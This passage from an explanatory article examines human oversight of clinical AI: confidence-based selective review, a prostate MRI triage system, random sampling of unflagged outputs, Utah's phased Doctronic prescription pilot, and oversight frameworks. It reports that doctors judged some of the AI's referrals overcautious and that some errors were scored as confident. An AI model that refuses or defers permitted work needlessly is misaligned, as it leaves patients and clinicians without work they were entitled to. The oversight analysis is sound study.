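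The good result for liver cancer is less impressive because the software was often accepting a diagnosis that a person had already made. With the full records, a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports was as accurate overall as the model. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, accuracy in the accepted half fell below the 95% target.

The 95% target suits some uses better than others. A tool that makes 30 errors in 1,000 outputs would meet it without any review. But a stricter target needs more test cases. With 300 test cases and half of them accepted, a tool can make up to three errors in those 150 and still pass at 95%, but a single error makes it fail at 98%. When Qiu and colleagues tried the 98% target, the procedure sent every case to clinicians in more than 85% of their simulations, even for the two groups of acute cases.

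These tests did not involve clinicians or measure review time. They show that a score can concentrate the AI's errors in the cases clinicians review, but not that clinicians would catch those errors. Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis from the reviewer by default, because the score selects cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong, and seeing a wrong diagnosis could mislead the reviewer.

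### Prostate scans that no radiologist reads

A semi-autonomous system applies the same idea to images. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses an example for prostate MRI. (The MDR is the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and SaMD means software as a medical device.) The software sorts scans into confident negatives, uncertain negatives and likely cancers. Confident negatives become final diagnoses without a radiologist's review, and radiologists read the rest.

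This arrangement limits the kinds of harm the software can do alone. A radiologist reads every suspicious scan, so the software can miss a cancer but can't send a healthy man for a biopsy. The arrangement may save radiologists only a modest amount of work. Shojaei and colleagues collected no performance data, but they cite another study in which AI triage of prostate scans cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

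A legal analysis found that duties of human oversight come almost entirely from the AI Act, and that guidance on how to carry them out is limited. Unlike the AI Act, the device regulation requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious. This duty suits semi-autonomous software, because radiologists cannot override the software on scans they never open, and a fault may only become clear after 20 missed cancers when a single one may look like bad luck.

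### Errors that look certain

The main objection to lighter review is that the software may score the most dangerous errors as safe. One patient in Qiu and colleagues' study had an inflamed gallbladder, but the agent diagnosed biliary colic, a milder gallstone problem. The case scored 0.85 and was in the accepted half because there was enough evidence for a diagnosis. The score only detects missing evidence, so it could not show that the agent had misread the evidence it had.

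Repeating the consultation solved that case, because the other four runs gave the right diagnosis. It did not help with some of the liver cancers, where all five runs gave the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs is evidence that the model is consistent but does not establish that its diagnosis is correct.

Random sampling can estimate how many confident errors get past review, but it prevents very few of them. In the example, six of the 700 unflagged outputs are wrong, and a random sample of 35 has about a 73% chance of including none of them. If the hospital handles 1,000 outputs a day and draws this sample daily, after 20 days the reviewer will have checked 700 unflagged outputs, about six of them wrong, and would have caught about five of the errors. By then about 120 unflagged errors will have occurred, and at least 114 will have reached patients.

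Those five errors can still be valuable. If they have something in common, such as an unusual drug or a new scanner, the hospital can flag similar outputs from then on. Managers can also use the estimate to see whether errors are becoming more common among unflagged outputs. A hospital can sample more of the outputs that could do the most harm, perhaps checking half of the dose changes and 2% of the letters. It can also mix sampled outputs with flagged ones so that reviewers don't check the sampled ones less carefully.

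Sampling fails if the reviewer cannot recognise the error either. If a scan shows no visible sign of a cancer, or a scribe's note omits something that nobody recorded, even a careful reviewer will find nothing wrong. The hospital has to wait for later diagnoses to learn about these errors.

The objection is also weaker if full review would have missed the same errors. At a detection rate of 50%, clinicians who reviewed everything would catch about three of the six confident errors, and probably fewer if confident errors are also more convincing. The harm to patients from lighter review therefore depends on how many errors clinicians catch now, which few hospitals have measured.

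### Reducing review in stages

A hospital that is unsure whether a tool is safe can begin with full review and reduce it as evidence builds. Utah has planned this in detail for its pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The software asks the patient about side effects and changes in health, checks for drug interactions, and recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

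The state's licensing division and AI policy office describe three phases in an April 2026 letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*. The patient numbers come from Healthesystems' summary of the contract.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
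| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, soon after it goes out |
| Three | Everyone after that | A random sample, with 5–10% checked each month |

Utah has not yet reduced review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the pilot was still in phase one, with no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month contract in January, so the pilot will have little time to test lighter review unless the state extends it.

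The early results give some idea of how well the software chooses cases for review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and the rest overcautious.

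These percentages imply that for every 1,000 requests, the software made about 193 justified referrals and recommended about 65 renewals for which the doctor wanted more information. It therefore picked out about three-quarters of the requests that needed a doctor's attention. That would be above the 62.5% break-even point in the invented example, although wanting a laboratory result is different from finding an error. In phase three, doctors would see only three to seven of those 65 renewals.

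These figures may make the software look better than it is. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they might not notice a question it had failed to ask. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the state has begun an independent review.

Phase one is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of its 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were seriously harmed, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or one in 420. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before phase two but sets no numerical threshold for it.

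In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, partly because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, although the programme aims to do without full review. In October Utah announced three more clinical pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). They cover physical therapy plans, prescription refills and acne treatment, and all begin under phased oversight by licensed clinicians.

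A hospital copying this approach could avoid some of the argument by publishing in advance how many cases it needs, how many serious errors would stop the move to the next phase, and what would send the tool back to full review. It should probably also treat updated software as a new tool, with at least a short period of full review.

### Dividing the work of oversight

Selective and staged review both depend on people who never see the patient, such as the analyst who sets the cut-off and the manager who decides when a phase ends. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for dividing this work. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on what human oversight means.

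Their framework separates a task from its oversight. In one example, a radiologist uses AI to look for bleeding on a head CT scan. Correcting an error in one patient's report is real-time oversight. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many patients, as when a safety officer checks whether the model's accuracy is drifting. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. For example, a hospital officer might use patients' reports to require the developer to retrain the model.

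Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form is a handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails. Detecting errors is harder, and synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, is the hardest. They also provide a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene, which a hospital could use to find unassigned duties. However, no trial has tested the framework, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

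In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that policymakers rely too much on clinicians to check AI. He explains in an interview with the University of Michigan Law School that a clinician with the time and expertise to do so will often be unavailable. A tool that can do an eye specialist's work but needs an eye specialist to check it is of little use to a clinic without one.

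Price's remedies include testing AI with little clinician oversight, and would move much of the responsibility to regulators, developers and hospitals. Hospitals would monitor how well people and software perform together and have to say what they expect of the clinician. He points out that explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking whether it is right are different jobs. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026), he adds that health systems need a way to share what they learn, because a hospital that notices a fault has no obvious means of telling others.

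The strongest objection is that small hospitals lack the staff and money for this work, as Price acknowledges. They also lack data. Suppose a small hospital has 50 unreviewed outputs a week and checks five of them. To be confident that the error rate was below 1%, it would have to check about 300 outputs and find no errors, which would take 60 weeks. Twenty such hospitals could do it together in three weeks.

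Pooling can hide a failure at one hospital, because the same tool can work at one hospital and fail at another, as the pneumonia algorithm did. If the error rate were 0.5% at 19 of the hospitals and 10% at the twentieth, the pooled rate would be just under 1%, and the group would look safe. A shared programme therefore has to report each hospital's results as well as the pooled rate. At five checks a week, the failing hospital would find an error about every two weeks, often enough to raise suspicion within a couple of months.

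A small hospital with no such programme to join could decline the tool or have its clinicians review every output. Price argues that clinicians in poorly funded hospitals have the least time to review outputs well.
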